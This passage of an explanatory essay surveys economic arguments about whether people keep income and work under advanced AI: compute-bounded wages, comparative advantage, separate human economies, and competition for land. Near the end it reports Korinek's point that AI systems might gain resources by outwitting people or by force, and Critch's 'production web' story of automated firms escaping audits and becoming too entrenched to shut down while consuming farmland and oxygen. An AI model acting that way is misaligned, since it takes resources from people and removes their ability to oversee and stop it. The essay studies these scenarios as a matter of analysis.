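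The proof also compares AGI with a world that has no automation by compute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, point out that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might not benefit workers. In the example, suppose that computers can already write reports very cheaply but can't cook. People then spend all their time cooking and earn 1 unit an hour, because each hour of cooking completes one unit. When machines learn to cook, the wage drops to 0.83 while total output rises from 20 units to 183.

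With more tasks, the drop can be much larger. If a unit of output needed ten equally demanding tasks, a person would make 0.1 units an hour without computers. With nine tasks automated and plenty of compute, she would earn 1 unit an hour for doing the tenth. Once AI could do the tenth task too, her pay would fall back to 0.1 units an hour, 90 per cent below its level just before AGI. Restrepo's claim would still hold, since she would earn no less than people did before computers.

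Restrepo's own account of the transition allows for sudden drops like this. If firms are waiting for better algorithms, they automate each task as soon as they can, and workers take a pay cut when their last protected task is automated. If firms are waiting for more compute, wages adjust smoothly and total pay rises throughout. Smith mentions a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh with a similar collapse at the end, when people stop supplying something machines need and become a poor substitute for the machines.

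### How small labour's share could get

Restrepo uses estimates of the human brain's computing power to suggest how small labour's share of income might become. If replacing one person takes 10^16 operations a second, replacing 8 billion people would take 8 × 10^25. If the economy had 100 times that much computing power, labour could receive at most 1/101 of total income, or about 1 per cent.

This figure depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's compute, which ranges in the paper from 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second. With the same amount of compute in the economy, the lower estimate would limit labour's share to 0.1 per cent and the higher one to 50 per cent. A job may also take much less compute than the brain of the person who does it, as arithmetic does on a pocket calculator, and labour's share would then be smaller. The economy is far from this point, however. Restrepo puts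 existing compute at about 10^21 operations a second, citing an estimate from 2023. It would have to grow 8-million-fold to reach the level in the calculation.

Wages need not fall when labour's share of income does. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the decline in labour's share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in real wages in the United States between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. But in their model, wages peak at a certain labour share and fall if the share drops further. Their data come from economies that couldn't function without human work, so they are weak evidence about an economy that could.

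### Work that only a person can do

All of Restrepo's limits on pay assume that enough compute could do anyone's job. If customers insist on a human cook, the restaurant can't threaten to replace her with a machine, and her pay can rise with the customers' incomes.

Susskind describes two kinds of work that might be protected in this way. The first is work that people prefer to get from a person. They may admire how someone made a thing, as with a hand-tailored suit, or enjoy watching people test their abilities. Chess has become hugely popular even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and a human partner now probably adds nothing to a machine's play. People may also want someone who feels for them. Susskind thinks professionals exaggerate this reason, because most of an accountant's clients want a correct tax return more than personal contact. But a dying patient may want another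 person to understand her suffering, and a machine that only recognises it might not be enough.

The second kind is work that people believe a human should do for moral reasons, such as sentencing a criminal or deciding to fire a weapon.

Susskind doubts that tastes or moral objections would fully protect human work. Tastes can change, and few people would stay loyal to a human doctor if an AI one were far more likely to cure them. A moral objection can last only if it doesn't depend on results. If people want human judges because they think humans decide better, their objection to AI judges disappears once AI judges decide better.

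Restrepo goes further and suggests that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if the alternative was equivalent to a tireless team of the world's best. Thompson and colleagues reply that sport is worth watching because people struggle at it, so it is hard to see what amount of compute could replace a runner. They also show that this might not matter much for growth, because output can keep growing if there is enough other work that AI can do.

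The examples suggest that some people would keep well-paid work, but not that most would. Few people earn a living from chess, for example. These preferences would also help human workers more than they would help human-run firms. A diner may care that a person cooked the meal without caring whether software wrote the menu and chose the cook. Susskind suggests that people might value a human leader who reflects on a company's big decisions, but the company's staff would probably care about that more than a customer buying steel would.

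### The horse comparison

Critics of the argument often point to the decline in horse numbers. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the world has 40 per cent fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe has 90 per cent fewer. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that numbers in the United States were 70 per cent below their peak by 1950 and 85 per cent below by 1960. Horses must have had a comparative advantage in something, as every worker does, but that didn't make them worth keeping.

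The more general objection is that even if comparative advantage holds, the wage at which everyone can find work could fall below the cost of food. The forum essay adds that about a fifth of people in Africa are already undernourished, without any competition from AGI. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that AGI could push pay below subsistence for workers generally.

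Smith accepts most of this. He thinks horses lost out because the urban land and human care they needed became more valuable in other uses, and he says AI could do the same to people by bidding up the price of energy. He replies mainly that governments would step in to save human lives, as they never did for horses.

Another reply is that AI may never be a perfect substitute for people. *You are not a horse* concedes that cheap, perfect substitutes would take all the work, but argues that the comparison with horses depends entirely on assuming perfect substitution. That is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the comparison is conclusive, but it doesn't help Smith, who claims that people could keep good jobs even if AI were better at everything.

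People also differ from horses in that they can own things. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off, because they would have income from investments and other sources. But people would then depend on what they own, and someone who owns nothing would have only her wage. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out the income from it.

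### When hiring a person isn't worth the trouble

A worker can also cost more than she saves. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, the blogger Steve Newman argues that Smith overlooks the materials people waste and the time it takes to hire and instruct them.

When compute is cheap, the materials a worker wastes can keep her from being hired at any wage. Suppose that a machine uses ingredients worth 4 to make a meal, while a cook spoils a few and uses 5. When r is 200, the machine's meal costs 14, including ingredients, so a restaurant can pay the cook up to 9. When r is 2, the machine's meal costs 4.10. The cook's ingredients alone cost more than that, so the restaurant wouldn't hire her even if she worked for nothing. An AI surgeon that saves more patients than a human surgeon has the same kind of advantage, but the difference is in lives rather than ingredients.

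Instructions are different because the AI manager that gives them also uses compute. If explaining a job takes 1/50 of an hour of compute and the cook then saves 1/20 of an hour, she is worth hiring at any value of r. But if machines improve enough to make 100 meals an hour, she saves only 1/100 of an hour, and explaining the job takes more compute than doing it. Improvements in AI can therefore end her job even if a fall in its price would not.

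One reader replied to Newman that AI systems would be too busy with things like fusion research for anyone to use them on ordinary jobs. That would answer the point about ingredients, since a high r makes the cook's savings large compared with her waste. But instructions would become more expensive too, so the reply doesn't answer the point about them.

Newman also doubts that people could retrain fast enough. Smith shares this worry and imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years, then being moved to more valuable work after the medical schools have closed.

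### How long compute would stay scarce

Newman and Smith continued the argument by email, and Newman published the exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith* (2024). Newman asks why somebody who cared only about wealth would spend anything on keeping human workers alive when the same resources could build more chip factories. Smith replies that this depends on how easily energy can be turned into compute, and mentions Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman answers that the world economy would presumably keep building factories anyway, and Smith agrees.

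Smith and Newman end up agreeing on nearly everything. People would have plenty of work if the supply of AI had a natural limit or if governments set one, for instance by capping the electricity that goes to data centres. Without a limit, governments could still share out the wealth from natural resources so that people wouldn't need jobs. If governments didn't do that either, a large part of the population could become destitute, though Smith adds that this would happen only if AI could replace every human skill. Newman doesn't expect a natural limit. If he is right, comparative advantage will protect workers only where governments limit AI.

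Thompson and colleagues give some reasons to expect a natural limit, or at least a long delay. Processors used to get much cheaper every year for the same performance, but the annual improvement fell from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. The chips used for AI have improved for longer, but they face the same physical limits. They also cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would remain cheaper in many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

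More recent figures offer evidence both for and against this view. *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on the best models. That is far fewer than the several billion people in the world's workforce, although the same chips could run billions of agents on more efficient open models. Epoch AI also found that the cost of a given level of AI performance in maths, science and games had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate it would fall a hundredfold in 22 months, and so would a person's maximum pay in any work where AI already matched her. But few jobs consist only of such work, and cameras, robots and installation haven't become cheaper nearly as fast.

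### Managers and workers in mixed firms

Even if there is work for everyone, AI could change who supervises whom. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model firms in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable "solvers". Solvers resemble managers such as Alfred Sloan, who once ran General Motors and wrote that he worked fairly hard, but only on exceptions.

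In the model, compute is plentiful compared with human time, and firms can turn it into any number of AI agents that all have the same knowledge. The effects depend on how much the agents know and whether they can work alone.

Suppose first that the agents can work alone but know only as much as a routine worker. The best human solvers stop helping human workers and supervise AI agents instead. The remaining human workers have to take their problems to less able solvers, some of whom were routine workers until recently. The most knowledgeable people gain, while the least knowledgeable lose because they get worse help and have to compete with AI for routine work. AI has taken over work in these firms, but people manage it, so the firms are not AI-run. Ide and Talamàs cite reports from investment banks, where AI now does some of the work that used to bring junior analysts into contact with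 senior partners.

If the agents know as much as a human solver, workers take their problems to AI, and the less able human solvers go back to routine work. The least knowledgeable people now gain because expert help has become cheap. The most knowledgeable gain again, by using very capable agents for their routine work. Only people in the middle, who are most like today's middle managers, move down. A firm like this could employ as many people as before while AI took over much of its management.

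A government could allow AI to advise people but not to work alone. AI could still take over much of the solvers' job, which is advising. In the model, this rule helps the least knowledgeable most, because they get expert advice without AI competing for their jobs. The most knowledgeable do worse than with AI that can work alone, because they can't hand routine work to it and have to compete with it as advisers. Total output is also lower, but pay is more equal.

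## The view that a separate human economy could carry on

People who had nothing to sell to AI-run firms could still work for one another. If they kept their land, tools and knowledge, they could go on producing whatever they produced before, however rich the AI-run economy became. Their own economy would only have to provide its members with food, housing and medical care, not match the AI-run one. People who hold this view can accept that the human economy would decline relative to the AI-run one. They deny only that it would be worse off in absolute terms.

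### The argument from self-sufficiency

Tim Worstall gives the clearest version of this view in the Adam Smith Institute's *But what if AI and the robots do take all our jobs?* He argues that if the machines' output reaches ordinary people, those people will be rich. If it doesn't, they will still want bread and haircuts, and they can earn a living by supplying each other. He concludes that machines could never take over all production and leave people "without both jobs and consumption". Restrepo's no-AGI zone is a formal version of the second case.

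Worstall's historical example is farming, which once employed 80 per cent of workers. Machines replaced nearly all of those workers, and people who own neither land nor tractors now have more food at lower prices. But this example supports only his first case, since the former farm workers found other employers and bought their food. If nobody had wanted to hire them, most could not have gone back to growing food for one another, because they did not own the land.

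*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares humanity's prospects with those of aristocrats in the industrial revolution. In its account, aristocrats lost their dominance as a class, but many of them prospered because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. The comparison is optimistic, though, because aristocrats owned much of the land and could collect higher rents as towns and industry grew, a protection their tenants lacked.

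*Can homo sapiens sustain an economy parallel to AI's?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, supposes that the AI-run part of the world has no use for "traditional" people but respects their property. It asks whether these people would have to agree not to trade with the outside, or would trade locally out of self-interest. The closest precedent it offers is the Old Order Amish, who trade mostly among themselves and avoid much modern technology. The answer to its question depends on whether people have anything to pay outsiders with.

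### What people would have to keep

Self-sufficiency requires secure property, and protection from theft is not enough to provide it. A farmer who owns her field can keep farming it, but a tenant could legally lose hers when her landlord gets a better offer. Most people in rich countries own no farm, mine or factory, so even if humanity kept its land, most people might have none to work on.

Owners also need a government that will enforce their rights. Thompson and colleagues worry that the shareholders of AI firms could become so much richer than workers that they gain overwhelming political power. People in a human economy with a tiny share of the world's wealth would then depend on the goodwill of a government they had little influence over.

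The argument also assumes that a smaller economy could still support complex industries. Restrepo's proof relies on constant returns to scale, which means that a zone with 1 per cent of the workers can make 1 per cent of what the whole economy used to make. This is plausible for haircuts, but less so for industries with high fixed costs. If a medicine factory costs 10 million a year to run, plus 2 for each patient it supplies, the medicine costs 3 each with 10 million patients and 102 each with 100,000. Thompson and colleagues doubt the assumption for a different reason, that human work can't replace some scarce materials, such as rare earth minerals. A country of 100 million people with its own mines could probably carry on much as before, but a valley of 10,000 would have to give up most modern goods or buy them from outside.

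A separate human economy might also depend on imports from the AI-run one. By the time people wanted to separate, their firms might have spent years buying AI-made software, machine parts and drugs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence step by step, raises the possibility that markets would stop maintaining supply chains people need to survive if human customers commanded an ever-smaller share of resources and suppliers found AI-focused business more profitable. For example, an AI-run factory that supplied a town's water pumps could switch to making only cooling pumps for data centres.

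The town could start making pumps again if anybody still knew how. Knowledge is the easiest thing on the list to keep, since an AI-run firm can use a design without preventing anyone else from using it. The human economy might even copy useful ideas from the AI-run one, such as better seeds. But a lot of practical knowledge exists only in the people who do the work, and it can disappear within a generation if people stop doing that work.

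### The pull of cheaper goods

Even a large and well-equipped human economy would need its members to keep buying from each other. Suppose a household spends 100 a month, half of it on goods that AI-run firms sell for one-tenth of the price. Buying those goods from the AI-run firms would cut their cost from 50 to 5, so buying them from humans costs the household an extra 45 a month. Some people would pay this for a way of life they valued, as the Amish give up conveniences for theirs. Most households would probably not give up nearly half their budget to keep human-run firms open.

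This loss of business to the outside is called leakage, and it affects work as well as shopping. A nurse who earns 100 inside and buys only local goods lives no better than someone who earns 55 and shops wherever she likes. She would gain by leaving for any similar job that paid more than 55, even if it paid less than 100.

Savers also have a reason to leave the human economy. If human-run firms pay a return of 5 per cent a year and AI-run firms pay 15 per cent, 1,000 in savings grows in ten years to about 1,630 if invested in human-run firms and 4,050 if invested in AI-run ones. Human-run firms would then have trouble raising money to replace their tools.

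Firms in the human economy would themselves be tempted to buy supplies from the AI economy. Suppose a loaf costs a bakery 4 to make, half for wages and half for flour and equipment. If AI-run suppliers charge one-tenth as much for the flour and equipment, the bakery can make the loaf for 2.20. A competing bakery that buys only from human-run suppliers has to switch too or lose its customers. Once the last human-run mill has closed, both bakeries depend on AI-made flour, even though people still run them.

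### What the household has to sell

The household can't spend 5 a month outside unless it has something that outsiders will accept. It could work for an AI-run firm or sell goods that outsiders prefer people to make. It might also receive dividends, welfare payments or charity. These would matter most if wages collapsed. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

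One household can switch to outside goods without noticeably affecting its own income, but the sums change if every household switches. Suppose a thousand of these households, which have been living by selling to each other, all switch at once. Each saves 45 on its bills but loses an average of 50 in income, because its neighbours now buy half as much from it. Half of everyone's working time is now free. If a household can use that time to earn 5 outside, it can buy exactly what it bought before, and if it can earn 20, it has 15 to spare. If the households can earn nothing outside, they can't pay for the imports, so they go back to making their own shoes.

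Leakage is therefore less of a threat than it looks, as long as people pay for imports out of what they earn. Trade with the outside either makes the households better off as a group, though some may lose, or it stops. People with nothing to sell to the outside would trade locally even without an agreement, because they would have no alternative.

The danger is that people could pay for imports by selling what they own. A household that sells a field for 100 can buy its imports for 20 months. If it spends the money this way, it ends up with neither the field nor the means to buy more imports, and by then the local shoemaker may have closed. A household that invested the 100 in AI-run firms might do very well, but the human economy would still have lost the field. Each sale harms the neighbours only a little, so a community that wanted to keep its land would probably need a rule against selling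 to outsiders.

### A model in which people buy nothing from superintelligence

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* that people might refuse to buy from much better producers without being told to. In their model, every agent, which can be a person, an AI system or a whole country, spends all its money each round in fixed proportions on its own goods and other agents' goods. In the next round, the sellers spend what they received. A dollar spent with a given seller always brings the same benefit, and the total amount of money never changes. This is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Over many rounds, each agent's average share of the money settles, and the agent chooses the spending proportions that give it the highest average benefit per round in the long run.

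Suppose that there are only two agents, and that A spends a fraction p of its money on B's goods while B spends a fraction q on A's. In the long run, A holds q/(p + q) of all the money, so

A's benefit per round = q/(p + q) × [p × b + (1 − p) × a]

where a is the benefit A gets from a dollar spent on its own goods and b is the benefit from a dollar spent on B's.

Suppose a is 1, b is 1.8, and B spends everything on A's goods, so q is 1. If A also spends everything on B's goods, each holds half the money and A's benefit is 0.9. If A buys only its own goods, it ends up with all the money and a benefit of 1. It therefore turns down goods that are 80 per cent better than its own. In an equilibrium, neither agent can gain by changing its spending alone. In general, no equilibrium includes trade unless each agent gets at least twice as much from the other's goods as from its own.

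B's goods are still useful, however. If B is in the same position and each starts with half the money, each gets 0.5 without trade and would get 0.9 with full trade. They miss out on this gain because each would do better by keeping the other's money. Even when the goods are more than twice as good, no trade is still a possible equilibrium, because an agent that buys from someone who never buys back eventually runs out of money.

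The conclusion about superintelligence comes from a version with two powerful AI agents and two people. Any buyer gets more from a dollar spent with either AI agent than from a dollar spent with either person. The AI agents therefore never buy from people, and money that people spend on AI goods never comes back to them. A person who kept spending a tenth of her money on AI goods would eventually have nothing left. In every equilibrium, people trade only with people, and AI agents only with AI agents, so the AI agents neither benefit nor harm people. The model therefore also describes a human economy carrying on beside an AI-run one, although it assumes that nobody needs land or energy.

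The result depends heavily on the assumption that the benefit per dollar is fixed, which amounts to assuming fixed prices. If money drained out of a real human economy, prices and wages there would tend to fall until some of its goods were cheap enough for outsiders to buy, which is how poor countries sell to richer ones. The model doesn't allow this adjustment, so it excludes comparative advantage from the start.

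Fixed benefits also mean that an agent with twice as much money gets twice the benefit from spending it on its own goods, even though it has no more labor or tools than before. Someone who bakes her own bread doesn't get more of it by paying herself 200 instead of 100. This odd effect is why A gains by keeping B's money in the example, and why goods have to be twice as good before anyone buys them.

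The other weakness is that the model's agents care only about the very long run. Suppose a million households trade evenly with one another, and one of them starts spending a tenth of its money on AI goods each round. In the model, this is a mistake because it eventually ruins everyone, including that household. But if each round lasts a month, it would take more than 500,000 years for half the community's money to drain away. If all the households did the same, it would take about seven months. Real households would therefore have good reason to buy the AI goods and leave the restraint to others. Cai and colleagues plan to study agents that care more about the near future, as well as economies in which the amount of money grows.

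They also give an example in which an agent does best by buying local. One supplier offers 9.8 units of benefit per dollar but spends only 1 per cent of its money on the agent's goods. Another offers 1 unit per dollar but spends half its money on them. By the model's formulas, the agent does slightly better buying only from the second supplier, getting 0.274 per round rather than 0.271. If the first supplier offered 10 units instead of 9.8, it would be the better choice.

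The paper's title therefore claims more than the model can support. The model supports only the more modest claim that, without savings or property to sell, people can't keep buying from an economy that buys nothing they produce.

### Whether buyers pay more for human work

People could most obviously sell work that outsiders want from a person. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person than for similar work made by AI. The figure doesn't show how much more they would pay, and respondents might not pay more in practice.

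The size of the majority that favours human work may not show how much extra people would pay for it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) collected about 2,400 survey responses on what people would pay for AI to take over everyday and work tasks. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, with an odds ratio of 1.45 for a one-time payment and 1.52 for a monthly one (a ratio of 1 would mean no link). But among people who were willing to pay, trust had no significant link with the amount. Attitudes to human work may follow the same pattern, with many people willing to pay extra but not very much.

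Experiments with labels give better evidence that the preference is real. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) summarises many of them. Participants liked a painting less, and rated it as less beautiful, less profound and worth less, when researchers told them AI had made it than when they believed a person had. This happened even when people said they couldn't tell human and AI works apart. Studies of music and news headlines found similar effects. The usual explanations are that people value the effort behind a work, a connection with its maker, and the maker's experience of life.

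These studies compare identical works, so they isolate the effect of the label. But a shopper usually chooses between different products, and the AI-made one may be better or cheaper. *Creative destruction* (2026) comes closer to this situation. In its experimental market, people and AI designed games, and the researchers measured how much consumers would pay for them. Consumers who didn't know who had designed the games would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's. Those who did know would still pay 6.0 cents more. The 0.8-cent difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79), and the researchers found no evidence that consumers preferred games because humans had made them. They had expected the experiment's design to favour human producers if anything, because consumers knew how much effort had gone into the games.

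Both sets of results could be right, since people may care more about who painted a picture than about who designed a game. The market experiment is still the better guide to what people would buy, because it let the quality of the products differ. But it covered only games, so its results may not hold for nursing or live music.

Sellers of human work would also have to prove that it was human. The main finding of *Beauty Is Human* is that people who love AI-generated art think a person made it. If buyers can't tell the difference, AI-run firms can charge the premium for human work by not disclosing how they made their products.

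### How large an economy this demand could support

Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects demand for human work to become a major part of the economy. He argues that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more in what he calls the relational sector, where the person who provides something is part of its value. He compares this with the move of 40 per cent of American workers from farms to factories and offices. Thompson and colleagues offer some support, citing evidence that people tend to shift their spending towards healthcare, entertainment and education as they get richer. But AI might also provide much of that.

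The size of this sector would depend on who received the income from AI as much as on people's tastes. Suppose a human economy used to produce 100, and the AI-run economy beside it now produces 1,000. If people who own shares in AI-run firms receive half of that and spend a tenth of their income on human work, they spend 50, enough to buy half of what the human economy used to produce. If they receive only 5 per cent and still spend a tenth of their income on human work, they spend 5.

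Even exports of 5 might be enough to keep a human economy going. In the household example, each 100 of spending included goods that AI-run firms could supply for 5. A human economy could pay for those goods by selling outsiders 5 worth of nursing, music and furniture, and it could keep making the other half of what it needed itself. It would be a small trading partner of the AI-run economy rather than a closed community, and it would still be vulnerable if its suppliers stopped selling to it.

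The evidence does not suggest that a preference for human work could support anything close to a complete economy. Where AI-run firms charge one-tenth as much, a buyer has to value the human version ten times as highly, and none of these studies found a premium near that size. People might pay it for a performance or for company in old age, but hardly for steel or grain. The demand would also come almost entirely from other people, so if a machine-only economy paid nothing to human shareholders, the human economy might have no outside customers for services such as nursing.

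## The view that a machine economy would outbid people for resources

A human economy that bought nothing from AI-run firms would still compete with them for land, energy and materials. If a firm could get more out of a field than a farmer could, it could pay more for the land. People who hold this view think the ordinary land market could force out the human economy, even if machines never attacked or robbed anyone.

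### People and machines as users of resources

Standard economics treats people as agents and machines as objects, so it counts spending on people as consumption and spending on machines as investment. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, drops this distinction. In his model, people and machines both supply labour, and both use up resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. Food for people serves the same economic function as electricity for machines. The model doesn't require machines to be conscious. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a Darden School of Business article about his work, Korinek complains that a human-centred view of the economy blinds people to how easily machines can replace human skills.

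The model has one equation for what the economy makes and one for who gets it:

output = F(human labour, machine labour, fixed factor)

output = what people absorb + what machines absorb

The fixed factor is something like land or energy. Each group grows if its members get more than they need to keep going and shrinks if they get less, which is how Thomas Malthus described human populations in 1798. Korinek then works out which combinations of people and machines an economy could support indefinitely, and calls their outer limit the absorption frontier.

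In his simplest version, machines and people do the same kind of work at different speeds:

output = land^α × (people × work per person + machines × work per machine)^(1−α)

where α is the share of output that goes to whoever owns the land. Suppose that α is one-half, there are 100 units of land, a person does 1 unit of work a year, and every person and every machine uses up 1 unit of output a year. Output is then ten times the square root of the total work. Without machines, the land supports 100 people, who make 100 units and use them all.

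If a machine works no faster than a person, the land still supports only 100 workers of either kind, so every machine takes the place of one person. If a machine does the work of four people, the frontier looks like this:

| Machines | People | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 67 | 133 | 200 |
| 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 300 | 54 | 354 |
| 400 | 0 | 400 |

The first 67 machines make more than they use up, and the surplus supports another 33 people. Beyond that point, each extra machine uses more than it adds, and the number of people falls. Under Korinek's formula, machines can help people only if their work per unit of upkeep, multiplied by 1 − α, is greater than a person's. In the example, a machine therefore has to do the work of more than two people. The threshold is higher than one person's work because a new machine adds labour but no land.

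The last row is the machine-only economy. Its 400 machines make 400 units, exactly what they use up, so it can carry on forever without human workers or customers. This shows that such an economy is possible, but not how the machines would come to have all the land.

### Why ownership decides the outcome

In the second row, people survive mostly on rent from land. The 67 machines earn 1 unit each, just enough to cover their upkeep. A person does a quarter as much work and earns 0.25. Wages therefore cover only 33 of the 133 units that people need, and rent covers the other 100. Korinek says this could mean either that people own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are free but own no property. Further along the frontier, machines own part of the land, and at the far end they own all of it.

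Better machines make ownership matter more. If a machine did the work of 100 people, the same land could support about 2,525 people, 25 times as many as before, provided people owned all of it. But a person's wage would be only 0.01, so anyone who had only a wage would starve.

Korinek finds that if machines keep improving, human wages and the number of people both tend towards zero, with three exceptions. People survive if AI systems never acquire property beyond their upkeep, if machines have no use for any of the fixed factors, such as land, that people's food and other goods require, or if human labour remains essential for something machines need. The second exception looks unlikely because machines can use almost any land for solar panels. The third requires a permanent bottleneck, and Restrepo expects firms to automate all bottlenecks eventually. If neither holds, people's survival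 depends on AI systems never acquiring property beyond their upkeep.

Korinek lists several ways AI systems might acquire resources. They could start out with some, or earn and save more than people do because they are more productive and more patient. They could also get them outside the market, by outwitting people or by force. He cites computer viruses as existing software that takes resources without paying.

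The model has some limits. Populations in rich countries don't keep growing until everyone is at subsistence, so the number of people in the table is better read as the amount of resources people command. Korinek allows for this by measuring people in "efficiency units", which rise with education and health as well as with births. The supply of land and energy may also be less fixed than it looks. People use only about 0.1 per cent of the energy that the Earth receives from the sun, and a very capable AI might find ways to use much more of the rest. This would delay the shortage, but machines that could multiply quickly would presumably use up the extra supply too.

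Korinek thinks this competition may already have begun, citing the rising wages of programmers and the rising price of land in Silicon Valley. These are weak signs, because both would also rise if technology companies were good at serving human customers. His national accounts for the United States in 2018 have the same problem. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, counts investment, which was 18 per cent of output, as absorbed by machines, compared with 68 per cent for human consumption. But investment includes the houses people live in and the factories that make their clothes.

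### The tenant and the landowner

Suppose a plot of land yields 10 a year when a person farms it and 100 a year when an AI-run firm uses it, after all other costs. The firm can pay up to 100 in rent, while a tenant farmer can pay at most 10, and only if she has something else to live on.

If only one AI-run firm wants the plot, it needs to offer the landlord just over 10. Rent rises towards 100 only if several such firms bid against each other. The tenant loses the plot in either case, but the landlord's gain depends on how much the firms compete. People who hope that ordinary landowners would share in the wealth of an AI-run economy are assuming that firms would compete for their land.

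In theory, an owner who farms her own plot can do at least as well as before. She can rent it out for up to 100 and buy her food, or ignore the offers and keep farming. If so many owners rented out their land that food became scarce, food prices would rise, but a person with her own field could still eat.

In practice, taxes might force her to let or sell the plot, though she would be paid well for it. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a plot that earns 100 a year is worth 2,000. A property tax of 1 per cent would cost her 20 a year, which is twice the value of her harvest.

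The tenant needs a job, and the wage AI-run firms would pay her depends on the price of compute. She can't fall back on working for her neighbours if they have lost their plots too. The separate human economy would then fail for lack of land, even if its members wanted to keep buying from each other.

People enhanced by technology could also outbid everyone else. The Darden School of Business summarises two scenarios from a paper by Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz. In one, the richest people buy technology that makes them so intelligent and productive that they are in effect a separate species. In the other, autonomous machines develop apart from people and pursue their own goals. In both, the enhanced people or machines command a growing share of scarce resources, until most ordinary people fall below subsistence. Villages where holiday-home buyers have priced out the locals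 are a mild version of the first scenario.

Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI systems to have a large advantage over people in competing for resources, because the cost of maintaining a person hardly changes, while the cost of computing has halved roughly every two years. If that continued for 20 years, an AI system would need about a thousandth of the resources it needs today to do the same work, while a person would need as much food as now. At first, the extra demand from AI systems would fall mostly on materials that people hardly use, such as silicon, and food and housing would become more expensive only later. Korinek and Stiglitz also point out that a government could tax the landowners' windfall and compensate everyone else, since taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. Korinek's other proposals include reserving some resources for people.

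### Whether production needs human customers

Many people find a machine-only economy absurd because they can't see who would buy its products. They argue that if nobody had a job, companies would have to support a basic income to keep their customers.

cousin_it (2026), in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this a fallacy. Anyone with a lot of food can give it to lions, which will provide all the demand one could want but very little in return. Companies sell things in order to get something back, and an AI-run company would have more to offer than a person without money. It would consume energy as people consume food, and other companies could hire it to do jobs. If such an economy needs a final purpose, growth will do. A company with a plot of land can make goods, sell them to other companies and use the proceeds to acquire more land.

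cousin_it expects people in that world to live like the small animals in the video game Factorio, which scurry around between automated factories. An animal might offer the factory owner twigs in exchange for leaving the local water alone. The owner would refuse, because the water makes goods that other companies will buy for more than the twigs are worth. This is the tenant's problem again.

Korinek also rejects the idea that production needs human demand. In the example, the demand comes from the upkeep of the 400 machines. A less extreme economy could run with very few human customers, as one of the post's readers suggested when he imagined robots building yachts for billionaires.

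The objection is therefore wrong as a claim about what is possible. A better reply is that somebody has to own the companies. Competition might force every company to invest as efficiently as it could, but that doesn't determine who receives the proceeds. If the owners are people, they can take the growth as income and spend it on whatever they like, so the economy will still serve them. cousin_it considers companies with a few people in charge, but thinks competition would make them behave like the fully automated ones. Andrew Critch and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagree mainly about whether it would.

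### The production web

In the first story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, competing technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can run their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every company adopts it.

The most automated companies can make deals faster than others, and they begin to trade mainly among themselves. They cover materials, property, construction and utilities, and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything join them. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The remaining human workers retire on generous terms. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit.

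Nobody has an obvious reason to object, because the web sells people many goods at very low prices. Antitrust law is little help, since its test is harm to consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too important to shut down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

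Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand more reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom until the stricter ones give in. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives the process, whoever takes each step. Critch argues that the process could therefore continue even if any one company were repaired or closed. Similarly, a group walking to a restaurant will usually get there even if one member wanders off.

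The story goes further than the land example because a farmer can refuse to sell her field, but nobody owns the atmosphere, so no one can refuse to sell it. Property rights would protect people from a higher bidder only where somebody holds the rights and a court will enforce them.

### If every company serves its shareholders, where do people lose?

Replying to Critch in the comments, Christiano agreed that competition would lead companies to automate, trade with each other and reinvest most of what they earn. But he thought a company loyal to its shareholders could do all this just as efficiently, and he couldn't see at what point it would use its resources against their interests. He argued that if food and oxygen were running short, a loyal AI chief executive would put as much effort into securing them as into building factories.

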